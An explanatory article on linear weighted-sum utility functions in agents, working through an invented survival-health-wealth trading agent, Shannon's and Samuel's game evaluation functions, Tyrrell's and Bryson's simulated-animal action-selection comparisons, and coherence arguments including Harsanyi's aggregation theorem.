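# Hand-weighted linear utility functions in agents, and the problems with fixed weights on survival, health and wealth

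## Choosing actions by a weighted sum of goals

A linear utility function is a formula for choosing between options when several things matter at once. Someone assigns each of these things a fixed number, called a weight. The formula multiplies the amount of each by its weight and adds up the results, and the option with the highest total is chosen. Programmers have used such formulas in game programs, simulated animals and robots, and civil servants use similar ones to compare policies. When the goals include survival, health and wealth, the weights determine how much danger to accept for a given gain in wealth, and many of the problems with fixed weights come from this trade-off.

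*Cognitive agents architecture and theory (CAAT)* defines an autonomous agent as anything that senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. This includes people, animals, some mobile robots and some software. Every such agent has to keep selecting its next action. An action is something the agent can do, and an outcome is the state of affairs that results from the action and from things outside the agent's control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who can take an umbrella or leave it at home. Depending on that choice and the weather, the walker ends up wet, dry with no umbrella to carry, or dry but carrying one. The walker values these outcomes for themselves, but values taking the umbrella only for the outcome it leads to.

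An attribute is a measurable feature of an outcome that the agent cares about. Health and wealth are the standard examples, and Abbas (2010) uses them to introduce the subject in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*. Some agents have one simple goal and need no trade-offs between attributes, but the textbook section *Agent Design Space* lists suffering, life expectancy, quality of life, cost and the risk of a lawsuit among the things a doctor must trade off. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the reason for reducing such a list to one ranking: a person facing a decision makes a single choice, and cannot pick one act on moral grounds and another on emotional ones. Scalarisation turns several attributes into one number, the outcome's utility, which measures how much the agent wants the outcome and need not track pleasure or money.

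For an agent that cares about survival $S$, health $H$ and wealth $W$, the linear utility function is

$$U = w_1 S + w_2 H + w_3 W$$

where the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are numbers that stay the same whatever the agent's situation.

### An agent with 60 health and 100 coins

The following agent is an invented example. Survival $S$ is 1 if the agent is alive and 0 if it is dead, health $H$ runs from 0 to 100, and wealth $W$ is a number of coins. The weights on $S$, $H$ and $W$ are 1,000, 5 and 1. At death, $H$ and $W$ also count as zero.

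The agent has 60 health and 100 coins, and it can either rest or take a trading trip. Resting adds 10 health at no risk. The trip lowers health by 5 and earns 150 coins, with a 2% chance that the agent dies.

| Outcome | S | H | W | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rests | 1 | 70 | 100 | 1,000 + 350 + 100 = 1,450 |
| Travels and survives | 1 | 55 | 250 | 1,000 + 275 + 250 = 1,525 |
| Travels and dies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

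The trip has two possible outcomes, so the agent needs a way to score the trip as a whole. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the expected utility of an action $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given that the agent does $A$. For the trip this comes to 0.98 × 1,525 + 0.02 × 0 = 1,494.5. Resting scores 1,450 for certain. The rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, so the agent travels.

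How dangerous would the road have to be before the agent stayed at home? Call the probability of death $p$. The two actions score the same when

$$(1-p) \times 1{,}525 = 1{,}450, \qquad p = \frac{75}{1{,}525} \approx 4.9\%$$

This fraction is the break-even risk. The numerator, 75, is the utility a safe return gains over resting. The agent earns 150 coins but ends with 55 health instead of 70, and each of those 15 points counts for 5. The denominator, 1,525, is the total utility the agent loses if the trip goes wrong.

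Because the survival weight is finite, the agent will accept some risk of death for any gain, however small. If picking up a single coin doesn't reduce its health, the agent compares a utility of 1,401 with the coin to 1,400 without it, and will accept any risk of death below about 1 in 1,400 to get the coin. Wahde (2007) raises the same difficulty in *Utility and rational decision-making*. Under the Archimedean axiom, an assumption of standard utility theory, a person must prefer a gamble between two dollars and death to one dollar for certain if death is unlikely enough. Wahde doubts that anyone would take the gamble for so little, but points out that people risk their lives daily by driving to save time or money.

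These figures depend on how the function treats death. If the agent has 1,000 coins instead of 100, its break-even risk for the same trip falls to 75/2,425, about 3.1%. It seems right that a richer agent is more careful. In another of Wahde's examples, a penniless person might accept a potentially lethal task for 10,000 dollars, while a millionaire would hardly find it worth any risk because another 10,000 dollars means little to him. But the linear agent values the 1,001st coin exactly as much as the first, and becomes more careful only because it would lose more coins by dying. If the coins it set out with still counted after its death, the break-even risk would be about 5.3% at every level of wealth.

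A 2% risk also accumulates when it recurs. Suppose the agent faces the same choice twenty times, and its health and purse are reset to 60 and 100 coins before each one. It travels every time, since 2% is below the 4.9% threshold, and its chance of surviving all twenty trips is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. The agent never weighs the one-in-three chance of death against the earnings from twenty trips, because it scores one trip at a time. The textbook section *One-Off Decisions* derives the rule of highest expected utility for agents that act for a single step. An agent that acts repeatedly would have to score whole sequences of actions.

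### Scoring outcomes and scoring actions

The weights in the example apply to features of outcomes. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, use the same setup, in which actions result in outcomes and agents have preferences over outcomes. The trip's score of 1,494.5 comes entirely from its possible outcomes and their probabilities. If bandits raise the risk to 6%, the score drops to 1,433.5 and the agent rests, although the weights stay the same.

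A designer can also attach scores to actions directly. Wahde describes a model of Stentor, a single-celled animal that anchors itself to a rock and sweeps food into its mouth. It has one feeding behaviour and four ways of avoiding a noxious substance, the most costly of which is to let go of the rock. In the model, feeding has a constant utility. The utility $U_i$ of each avoidance behaviour follows

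$$\frac{dU_i}{dt} + a_i U_i = b_i X$$

so that it builds up while the stimulus $X$ is strong and leaks away when the stimulus fades. The animal does whatever currently has the highest utility. With well-chosen constants the model reproduces the real animal's shifting sequence of responses quite accurately, although no term in it stands for being poisoned or going hungry. All of that sits in the constants $a_i$ and $b_i$.

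This takes little computation and needs no forecast of what an action will lead to, but it puts the burden on whoever sets the numbers. Wahde calls assigning utilities by hand unmanageable for robots with more than a few behaviours, since the designer must work out how useful each behaviour would be in every relevant situation. He and his colleagues evolve the functions by computer instead. The trading agent shows that a designer can make a mistake even with two actions. Its present state scores 1,400; resting raises the score by 50, and a trip normally raises it by 125. If the designer wrote "rest 50, trade 125" into the program, the agent would set out on a trip however many bandits were on the road.

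### What a weight means

The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, the amount of one attribute the agent will give up for one unit of another. Here $w_2/w_3 = 5$, so the agent will pay up to 5 coins for a point of health, whether its health is 95 or 5 and whether it owns ten coins or ten thousand. Abbas shows that the same formula for two attributes has a constant exchange rate everywhere and identifies this as its weakness, giving wealth and breathable air as a pair for which it clearly fails.

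The survival weight is equivalent to 1,000 coins or 200 points of health, but an agent that dies also loses its health and coins. Dying at health 60 with 100 coins therefore lowers its utility by 1,400.

The weights are meaningless without their units. If the designer records health as a fraction from 0 to 1 instead of a score from 0 to 100, the weight of 5 must become 500. If it stays at 5, the agent will value a full recovery from near death at only five coins. Weights of 5 on health and 1 on wealth mean that one point of health is worth five coins, not that health matters five times as much as wealth. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, treats a weight as the value of moving from the bottom to the top of a chosen scale, so the weight depends on where the scale begins and ends.

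The textbook section *Preferences and Utility* does the same in a standard form, where each attribute runs from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best and the weights sum to 1. In this form, the trading agent's weights on survival, health and wealth are about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 if its purse can hold up to 250 coins, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 if it can hold up to 1,000. Raising the limit increases wealth's weight from a quarter of survival's until it equals survival's, but doesn't change the agent's choices.

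The choice of attributes can also change which option scores highest. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* scores two flats on location, size and cost, and the suburban flat gets 0 while the central one gets −2. Adding "short commute" and "can get up later" reverses the result, though both merely restate the good location. The additions in effect double the weight on location, which is easy to miss because each of the five numbers is modest.

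Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every outcome, never changes which action has the highest expected utility. Other changes can, even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's umbrella case, the chance of rain is 60%. If the utilities are 10 for dry and free, 5 for dry and encumbered and 0 for wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The same is true of the survival weight. With any positive $w_1$, a safe return ranks above resting and resting above death, but once $w_1$ passes 3,225 the break-even risk drops below 2% and the agent stays at home. A designer therefore needs to know how much worse death is than the other outcomes, not just that it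 is the worst.

### Three meanings of "linear"

The formula for $U$ is linear in its raw quantities, which means that each extra unit of an attribute always adds the same amount of utility. Wahde explains that a person whose utility is linear in money is risk-neutral and judges a bet only by its average payoff. Most people would accept an even chance of winning three dollars or losing two, but most would refuse the same bet at 300,000 and 200,000 dollars, whereas an agent with linear utility would accept both.

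Additivity across attributes is a weaker property. An additive utility function has the form $f_1(S) + f_2(H) + f_3(W)$, where each function may be curved, so the thousandth coin can add less than the first. Additivity still rules out interaction, where the value of one attribute depends on the level of another. *Preferences and Utility* gives the example of a plane booking and a hotel booking for the same day, each of little use without the other. The trading agent's attributes also interact, because coins are worthless to it when it is dead. Its formula can remain a plain sum only because the example counts a dead agent's coins as zero.

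The literature uses the labels "linear" and "additive" inconsistently. Abbas uses "additive value function" for the straight-line formula, while *Multi-criteria analysis* uses "linear additive model" for a weighted sum of value scores. In the second term, "linear" describes the adding and does not specify how each score relates to the raw quantity.

Expected utility is always linear in probabilities. If an outcome becomes half as likely, it contributes half as much to the average, whatever the shape of the utility function. The survival term depends only on this property, because $S$ takes just two values and any function of two values can be written as a linear one. The term's expected contribution is 1,000 times the probability of being alive.

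Most criticism of fixed weights on survival, health and wealth concerns the first two properties, which make an extra coin worth the same however many coins the agent has and whatever its health. An agent can give up both properties and still maximise expected utility. People dispute linearity in probabilities mainly when they hold that no sum of money could justify any risk of death, however small.

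## Hand-set weights in early programs and simulated animals

Formulas like the trading agent's go back at least to the first designs for chess programs. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that a machine could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. But there are about $10^{120}$ such lines, and a machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. It therefore has to stop after a few moves and estimate how good the position is. Shannon suggested a weighted sum for this purpose:

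$$f = \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is how many of item $i$ White has, $y_i$ is how many Black has, and $w_i$ is the item's weight:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Weakness in a pawn's position (doubled, backward or isolated) | −0.5 |
| Legal move available | 0.1 |

Shannon took the weights of 9, 5, 3 and 1 from the maxims of chess players, which he treats as generalisations from many games that can fail in particular positions. The weights of 0.5 and 0.1 are his rough estimates, and he offers the whole formula only as an illustration. Under these weights, a rook is worth five pawns and a knight is worth thirty extra legal moves.

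Shannon chose the king's weight differently. Because losing the king ends the game, he gave it a number larger than all the other terms could reach together. A side's other pieces add up to 39 at the start, and would total only 103 if all eight pawns became queens. He writes that any number above the maximum would do. The exact number doesn't matter because his machine uses only the order of the scores. It assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the machine, and chooses the move whose worst reply leaves the highest score. In Shannon's example, the worst replies to three possible moves score +1, −7 and −6, so the machine plays the first. Raising the king's weight from 200 to 2,000 would not change a move in any ordinary game. The trading agent, however, multiplies its survival weight by a probability, so the weight's exact size determines whether it travels.

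Shannon also limited the formula to positions in which no exchange is under way. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula gives White a nine-point lead that disappears on the next move. The weights also depend on the stage of the game, since an exposed king is a weakness only until the endgame. Shannon recommended separate programs for the opening, the middle game and the endgame, which implies that one set of weights would not suit a whole game.

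### Checkers weights that the program learned

Samuel used the same kind of sum for checkers in work published in 1959, and then had the computer find most of the weights. His program searched several moves ahead and scored the resulting boards. He describes the terms with small weights as intermediate goals. If the program can't search far enough ahead to find a way to win a piece, a better position suggests that it is heading towards winning one.

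Samuel kept two things out of the learning. The first was the rule that a player who cannot move loses the game. Since this can happen only once, the program tests for it separately and leaves it out of the sum. Shannon had included the equivalent event in his sum by giving the king a weight of 200. The second was the term for having more pieces than the opponent, which Samuel fixed because he regarded it as part of the program's instructions. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. Within this term, he also set the ratio of a king's value to an ordinary piece's by hand, at three to two.

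The program chose 16 further terms from a list of 38 and adjusted their weights as it played. After each move it compared the score it had earlier given to a board with the score it got by looking ahead from the next one. If the score had gone up, the terms that had counted in the earlier board's favour probably deserved more weight. The program recorded how well each term's sign agreed with the sign of these changes, and gave the largest weight to the term that agreed best. Samuel wanted a wide range of weights, so a term that agreed three times as well as another got eight times its weight. Once a term had shown the lowest agreement eight times, the program replaced it with one from the reserve list.

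In a first series of 28 games, all 16 terms started with equal weights. The program discarded and replaced 29 terms during the series. At least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some point, and two of them later regained the largest weight with their signs reversed. Samuel reports that a program could learn to play better than its author in eight or ten hours, but the weights seem to have been far from settled after 28 games. A person would probably have had trouble guessing them, since it wasn't clear whether some features were good or bad.

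Samuel knew that some features matter only in combination, so he added terms that equal 1 when two conditions both hold and 0 otherwise. Relating each of his 27 simple terms to every other would have taken 1,404 of these added terms, so the program could use only a small fraction of them at a time. A large part of the appeal of a plain sum was that it needs only one weight per feature.

Speed also mattered, because Samuel usually allowed the program about 30 seconds per move, and it had to score the board at the end of every branch it explored. Few scoring methods need less computation than multiplying and adding. A sum is also easy to read and to change. Anyone who knows chess can look at Shannon's formula and object to a particular number, and Samuel's program could swap one term for another without rewriting the rest. Video-game programmers still use the method for the same reasons, often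 under the name "utility AI". They use features of the situation to score each action open to a character, such as attacking, fleeing or picking up a health pack, and the character takes the action with the highest score. Many programmers shape the features with curves first, or multiply some of the features together.

### Food, ore and effort

In 1962 the psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot that, unlike a chess program, has to eat. The robot, which he called the fungus eater, collects uranium ore on a distant planet and runs on wild fungi that it must find. Looking for fungi takes time away from collecting ore, but if the robot runs out of energy it can't collect any more ore. The value of a fungus depends on how much energy the robot has left, and a fixed exchange rate between fungi and ore would not reflect that.

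In 1977, Jerome Feldman and Robert Sproull applied decision theory to the "hungry monkey" problem, a version of an old puzzle in which a monkey must move a box and climb on it to reach some bananas. They assigned a positive value to the bananas, negative values to the monkey's actions and probabilities to uncertain events, so that a program could compare plans by expected utility instead of accepting any plan that worked.

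ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking developed by John Anderson and colleagues, has a particularly simple formula of this kind in its early versions. The model chooses between rules for what to do next by computing

$$E = PG - C$$

where $P$ is the estimated probability that using the rule will lead to the goal, $G$ is the value of the goal and $C$ is the estimated cost of getting there, measured in time. $G$ works as an exchange rate between success and effort. Suppose a careful method succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 2, and a quick one succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of 0.5. With $G = 20$ the careful method wins by 16 to 11.5. With $G = 4$ the quick one wins by 1.9 to 1.6, and the choice switches at $G = 5$. A modeller who sets $G$ by hand is thus deciding how much trouble the goal is worth.

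### Tyrrell's simulated animal

Unlike these designs, the simulated animal in Tyrrell's doctoral thesis, *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993), has to deal with many needs at the same time. The thesis uses this small male animal to compare several published theories of how animals decide what to do. The animal's world is a grid of 25 by 25 squares with food, water, cover, cliffs, predators and potential mates scattered at random. Each day has 500 time steps, and the animal can live for at most ten days. At each step it must choose one of 35 actions, such as drinking, freezing, or moving in one of eight directions.

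Tyrrell divided the animal's life into 13 sub-problems. It has to find food and water, regulate its temperature, clean itself, escape predators, look out for them, stay near cover, avoid dangerous places and animals that might trample it, keep away from the edge of the grid, avoid getting lost, sleep in its den at night, and mate. It can see at most three squares away, often perceives things that aren't there, and is blind at night outside its own square. It has no possessions, so nothing in its formulas corresponds to the trading agent's coins.

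Health runs from 1 down to 0, at which point the animal dies. Old age, injuries and unmet needs all reduce it, but the losses from unmet needs are not proportional to the need. The animal's water level $w$ also runs from 0 to 1, and does no harm between 0.25 and 0.75. Below 0.25 it reduces health by

$$\left(\frac{0.25 - w}{0.25}\right)^2$$

so that a water level of 0.20 costs 0.04 of health and a level of 0.10 costs 0.36. The first missing units of water hardly matter and the last ones are deadly.

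The measure of success is how many times the animal mates before it dies, which stands in for genetic fitness. Survival does not count directly. Tyrrell left out the help that real animals give their relatives because including it would have required assumptions about how the relatives behave, which the test was meant to avoid.

Every theory needed numbers that its inventor had not supplied. Tyrrell programmed each theory, watched the animal, and corrected obvious faults where this did not change the theory's central idea. He then adjusted the numbers by trial and error, spending about the same time on each theory. He had hoped to adjust them with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection, but this proved impossible. He then tested the final version of each mechanism over about 1,650 lives in the standard world and ran similar tests in three variants, which changed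 the animal's perception, its navigation, or its movements and their costs.

Luck has a large effect on how often these simulated animals mate. In the standard world, the best version of the first mechanism below averaged 6.44 matings with a standard deviation of 6.42, which is why Tyrrell needed so many runs. He treats the comparisons between mechanisms as fairly weak evidence, since better-chosen numbers might have changed the results. He puts more trust in the faults he could trace to a mechanism's design.

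### Drives and reservoirs

The simplest theory gives each need a "drive", a number for how pressing it is. The animal serves the need with the strongest drive and ignores the others. These are some of the formulas in the version that Tyrrell settled on:

| Need | Strength of the drive |
|---|---|
| Escape a ground predator that is close and clearly seen | 0.99 |
| Avoid a dangerous place in the next square | 0.98 |
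| Sleep in the den | 0.95 × nearness of night |
| Drink | 0.95 × (deficit + deficit × water stimulus), up to 0.95 |
| Mate | 0.30 + 0.62 × mate stimulus |

The stimuli measure how good and how near a water source or a mate appears to be. Low health adds 0.1 to the drive to drink. The upper limits reflect the designer's priorities, with dangers that can kill at once ranked above thirst, and thirst above mating, which can reach 0.92. The limits differ only slightly, but the strongest drive takes complete control, so a drive at 0.99 overrides one at 0.95 as fully as a drive at 99 would.

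In Tyrrell's first formula for drinking, the drive depended only on how much water the animal lacked, and the animal walked past good water sources unless it was already on its way to drink. His second formula used both addition and multiplication to combine this deficit with a stimulus from water the animal could see or remember. Addition alone would make an animal that had drunk its fill want to drink whenever it saw a pool, and multiplication alone would leave an animal dying of thirst with no drive when no water was in sight. With a deficit of 0.4, the drive is 0.38 if there is no water around and 0.57 if the stimulus is 0.5. With no deficit, it is zero whatever the animal sees. Because the effect of the stimulus depends on the deficit, no sum of separate terms for the two could produce the same drives.

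With these corrections the animal averaged 6.23 matings across the four worlds. Some researchers had expected minor needs such as grooming would never win such a competition. Tyrrell avoided this by adjusting the formulas until each need won about as often as he thought it should. This worked, but it depended a good deal on his judgement.

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had proposed a different account of motivation, in which an urge builds up like water in a tank until something releases it. In the thesis's version, hunger raises the level of the food tank at every time step by 2.2 times the food deficit. External stimuli then add a second amount, which is a plain weighted sum:

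$$10 \times \text{food here} + 5 \times \text{food seen elsewhere} + 3 \times \text{food remembered}$$

The need with the largest total wins. Opportunities to mate are rare, so the animal's tank for mating kept filling and soon outweighed even the need to escape predators. Tyrrell capped the tanks and stopped them filling overnight, but the average only reached 2.71. The design was flawed because a tank's level depends on the past. Two animals that are equally hungry now can have very different levels if one has been hungry for longer, though that history has little bearing on what either would gain by eating now. Multiplying a weight by the present deficit at least bases the choice on the animal's current need.

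### Counting the same reason several times

Pattie Maes's theory produced the worst results, for a reason relevant to any method that adds things up. In this theory, actions form a network. A need such as hunger sends activation to the actions that satisfy it directly. If one of these is currently impossible, it passes the activation back to actions that would make it possible. For example, when an animal has no food in its square, hunger sends activation to eating, which passes it back to approaching food.

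The simulated animal has three ways of eating, one each for cereals, fruit and prey. When none of them was possible, all three passed activation to "approach food", which therefore counted the animal's hunger three times. This is the same mistake as scoring a flat's good location more than once, and it made "approach food" dominate the other actions even when it was a poor choice. Dividing by the number of inputs would correct this, but it penalised "explore", which receives activation from food, water and mating. Those are different goals, so their inputs ought to add up. The network doesn't record whether inputs come from the same goal or from different ones, so no rule for dividing worked in both places. Tyrrell tried a compromise halfway between dividing and not dividing.

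A feedback loop made the problem worse. An action that was not yet possible kept exchanging activation with the action that led up to it, so approaching water could be chosen over eating food right in front of the animal. The animal averaged 0.25 matings. Maes had reported that the network worked well on planning problems, and Tyrrell blames its failure here on the decision to send activation from hunger to "approach food" only through eating.

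The last of the published theories he tested, a design by Rosenblatt and Payton for controlling mobile robots, combines preferences from every need instead of picking one need to serve. Each need assigns preferences to many actions, the preferences pass down through a hierarchy, and the action with the largest total is chosen. In the first version, the total was a simple sum, and the animal spent all its time walking. Movement helps with almost every need, so the actions for moving collected more preferences than any others, and eating, drinking and mating were never chosen.

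The problem arose partly because a step towards food counted as much as a mouthful of it. Tyrrell introduced penalties for actions whose benefits are delayed or uncertain. For example, exploring for food might carry a time penalty of 0.5, and heading for a remembered water source an uncertainty penalty of 0.3, since a predator or a mate may well interrupt the journey. The penalties reduced the problem but did not remove it, and they were so severe that a very hungry animal would not approach food it could plainly see. The fault came from the number of weights being added, so changing their values could not easily fix it.

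### Why compromise actions matter

Despite these difficulties, Tyrrell preferred the robot design to the drives. His earlier paper, *Defining the Action Selection Problem* (1992), explains why. Maes's and Lorenz's theories and the drive model all choose the most urgent need first and then the best action for that need alone, so they can't select an action that is second best for two needs but best overall.

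The thesis begins with a picture of such a case. To the west of the animal is a food source of value 0.8. To the east are a food source and a water source, each of value 0.6. Suppose the value of a source to the animal is its quality multiplied by the need for it, and the needs are hunger $h$ and thirst $t$. Then going west scores $0.8h$ and going east scores $0.6h + 0.6t$, and east is better whenever

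$$t > \frac{h}{3}$$

When hunger is 0.6 and thirst is 0.4, going east scores 0.60 and going west scores 0.48. An animal that acts only on its strongest need, hunger, goes west for the better food and remains thirsty.

Tyrrell distinguishes needs that call for particular actions, such as eating, from needs that only rule actions out, such as keeping away from a cliff. An animal beside a cliff has many safe directions, and one of them may lead to food. If only the need to avoid the cliff counts, the animal moves directly away from it and ignores the food. Adding up the preferences from all its needs avoids this, because the cliff lowers the score of the direction towards it and leaves the other directions open.

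The thesis therefore still combines all the needs but replaces the plain sum with a new rule. Bryson, in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, reports that this rule, which singles out the largest input for an action and the strongest input against it, was much more successful than simple addition. An action can no longer win just by collecting many weak recommendations. However, the smaller inputs still have to count, though less than in a sum, because if only the largest input counted, the animal in the example would score west at 0.48 and east at 0.36 and miss the compromise again.

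Tyrrell also objects to Lorenz's and Maes's assumption that stimuli always add. Some real animals seem to respond to the product of two stimuli, as the simulated animal partly does when it is thirsty and sees water.

### Bryson's later test

Tyrrell considered his extended version of the robot design close to optimal. Bryson later retested it with Tyrrell's code, confirmed his results, and compared it with a much simpler program called Edmund. Edmund goes through an ordered list of needs and acts on the first one whose conditions hold, instead of adding preferences. Fleeing comes first, then mating, going home in the evening, looking around, using food and other resources, and sleeping. After acting on the need to go home or look around, Edmund skips that need for a few turns so that it can act on needs lower in the list.

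Bryson began with a program that did nothing except pursue mates. It lived for less than half a day on average but mated slightly more than twice, which was already far better than the animal with Maes's network. The full program needed several rounds of correction. It froze in front of ground predators that then killed it, for instance, and later wandered so far that it couldn't find its den. The final results, together with those from the thesis, were as follows:

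| Mechanism | Standard world | Changed perception | Changed navigation | Changed movement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maes's network | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Lorenz's tanks | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
| Tyrrell's extended design | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |
| Edmund | 9.12 | 4.02 | 9.67 | 11.23 | 8.51 |

Edmund did significantly better in three worlds and significantly worse in the fourth, and the overall difference is too small to be significant. So the animal that considers every need at every step has no clear advantage over one that ignores most of them. Bryson had even removed the only compromise action in Edmund's program while improving it. Compromises are clearly better in the situations that Tyrrell describes, but those situations may be too rare, or the gain too small, to make up for the difficulty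 of getting all the weights right.

Tyrrell's design had 264 weights to set. Of these, 189 were 1 or −1, but the other 75 took 37 different values. Edmund had 26 thresholds, such as how certain the animal must be that a predator is present before it runs. Twenty of them had one of four standard values. Bryson set the other six by trying random combinations in 4,400 lives and testing the most successful ones further, which improved the average by 25%. A linear regression had not helped, because it fits a separate constant effect for each threshold, and the actual effects were not linear and depended on each other.

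Tyrrell adjusted his weights by hand, without a search of this kind, so part of Edmund's success may be due to better tuning. But Bryson then tested both programs with much scarcer food, a condition neither had been tuned for. The average for Tyrrell's design fell from 8.31 to 6.08, while Edmund's fell only from 8.51 to 8.32. In the standard world, the extended design dropped from 8.09 matings to 4.77 with its weights unchanged, although it still did better than Edmund in the world with changed movement.

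## The arguments for adding goals together

Edmund did about as well as Tyrrell's design without adding goals together, so a designer needs a reason other than performance to use a weighted sum. One reason is that an agent without a steady exchange rate between its goals can waste what it has. Suppose the trading agent, with 60 health and 100 coins, sells a point of health for 3 coins and then buys it back for 10. Its health is 60 again, but it has only 93 coins. If a dealer keeps repeating both offers and the agent keeps accepting, the agent will have 2 coins left after fourteen rounds.

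The essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes the same argument with fruit. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has lost 3 apples and gained nothing, so she should have kept what she had, however much she likes oranges.

### One price within a budget

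The essay's main example is Robert, a hospital administrator who has \$100 million, many ways to spend it, and the sole aim of saving as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs \$100,000 and saves three lives, a liver transplant costs \$1 million and saves one, and training nurses in hygiene costs \$10,000 and saves an expected 100. If Robert spends the money as well as possible, there will be some price, perhaps \$500,000 per life, such that he takes every option that costs less per life and rejects every option that costs more. If no such price exists, he could move money from an expensive option to a cheap one and save more people.

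This is exact only when each option is small compared with the budget. If Robert has \$4 million left, he can't buy an option that saves 15 lives for \$5 million, and may have to settle for one that saves 8 lives for \$4 million. The price per life may also be known only within a range. If he accepts everything below \$500,000 per life, rejects everything above \$600,000 and has no options in between, any price between those two describes his choices equally well.

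Robert's price depends on his budget and his list of options. He places no value on money itself. With a larger budget he could afford some of the options he now rejects, and the price would normally rise. A designer who wrote \$500,000 into a program as the value of a life would have to change that figure whenever the budget changed.

The trading agent's price can likewise vary with its situation. Suppose it values each point of health at 10 coins when its health is below 50 and at 3 coins when it is above. At a health of 60, it will sell ten points for 3 coins each and pay up to 3 coins each to get them back. It will sell the next point for no less than 10 coins and pay up to 10 to get it back. A dealer can't profit from this agent, because the agent assigns one fixed value to each combination of health and coins and never accepts a trade that lowers this value. The argument therefore rules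 out two prices for the same point of health in the same state, but it doesn't require the same price in every state.

An agent can avoid the dealer's trap without having a single price for health. If it buys a point of health only for 3 coins or less and sells one only for 10 or more, it will never lose coins by trading in a circle. However, if one trader sells a point for 4 coins and another buys one for 9, the agent will refuse both offers and miss a profit of 5 coins. It can avoid this by considering the two offers together, since the pair leaves its health unchanged and adds 5 coins. The argument for a single price is therefore strongest for trades that the agent can foresee and plan as a group.

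### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a more general argument for adding. He was concerned with how a planner should combine the interests of different people, but the mathematics also applies to an agent with several goals. The theorem assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, and that the planner does too. It also needs a condition linking the planner's ranking to everyone else's. Danan and colleagues, in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem*, state the result for two versions of this condition. If the planner must be indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone else is, the planner's utility has the form

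$$U = \sum_i \theta_i u_i + \gamma$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility, $\theta_i$ is a fixed weight and $\gamma$ is a constant. Some of these weights could be negative. If the planner must also rank one gamble at least as high as another whenever everyone else does, the weights can all be zero or positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that uses little more than arithmetic. A planner is giving fruit to Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. For each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. The planner's utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. The planner compares two lotteries:

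| Lottery | 50% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Separately | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Since neither of them prefers one lottery to the other, the planner must be indifferent as well. Let $V$ be the planner's utility, with Ann's fruit written first. The expected utilities of the two lotteries are equal and $V(\text{coconut, coconut})$ is zero, so

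$$V(\text{apple, strawberry}) = V(\text{apple, coconut}) + V(\text{coconut, strawberry})$$

If Bob is certain to get a coconut, the planner has to rank gambles over Ann's fruit as Ann does. So $V(\text{apple, coconut})$ is Ann's utility for an apple multiplied by a weight. This weight is the planner's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. The same reasoning gives a weight for Bob. If both weights are 0.5, Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.8, the planner's utility for giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.7$.

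The weights come from the planner's own judgement about giving one person a banana and the other a coconut. The theorem doesn't determine what that judgement should be.

Coulhon and Mongin (1989) call Harsanyi's original proof faulty and offer another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that his proof relied on an unstated assumption that any outcome for one person can occur with any outcome for another. They consider this harmless in ethics, where a theory can cover imaginary cases. The assumption doesn't hold for the trading agent, which can't be dead and have 70 health. The theorem is still true without the assumption, but more than one set of weights may then fit.

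Applying the proof to a single agent, with health in Ann's place and wealth in Bob's, requires the agent to be indifferent between two gambles. One gives it an even chance of being healthy and rich or sick and poor, and the other an even chance of being healthy and poor or sick and rich. Ann may not care what fruit Bob gets, but an agent that needs its health to enjoy its money will care which combination it gets.

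### Adding utilities instead of coins

Even if the agent is indifferent between those gambles, Harsanyi's theorem only justifies adding the utilities of health and wealth, which may not be proportional to health points and coins. Suppose the agent's choices between bets on coins fit a utility of $\sqrt{W}$. Gaining 150 coins then adds 5.8 to that utility if the agent has 100 coins, but only 2.3 if it has 1,000. This agent meets the theorem's conditions just as well as one that values every coin equally.

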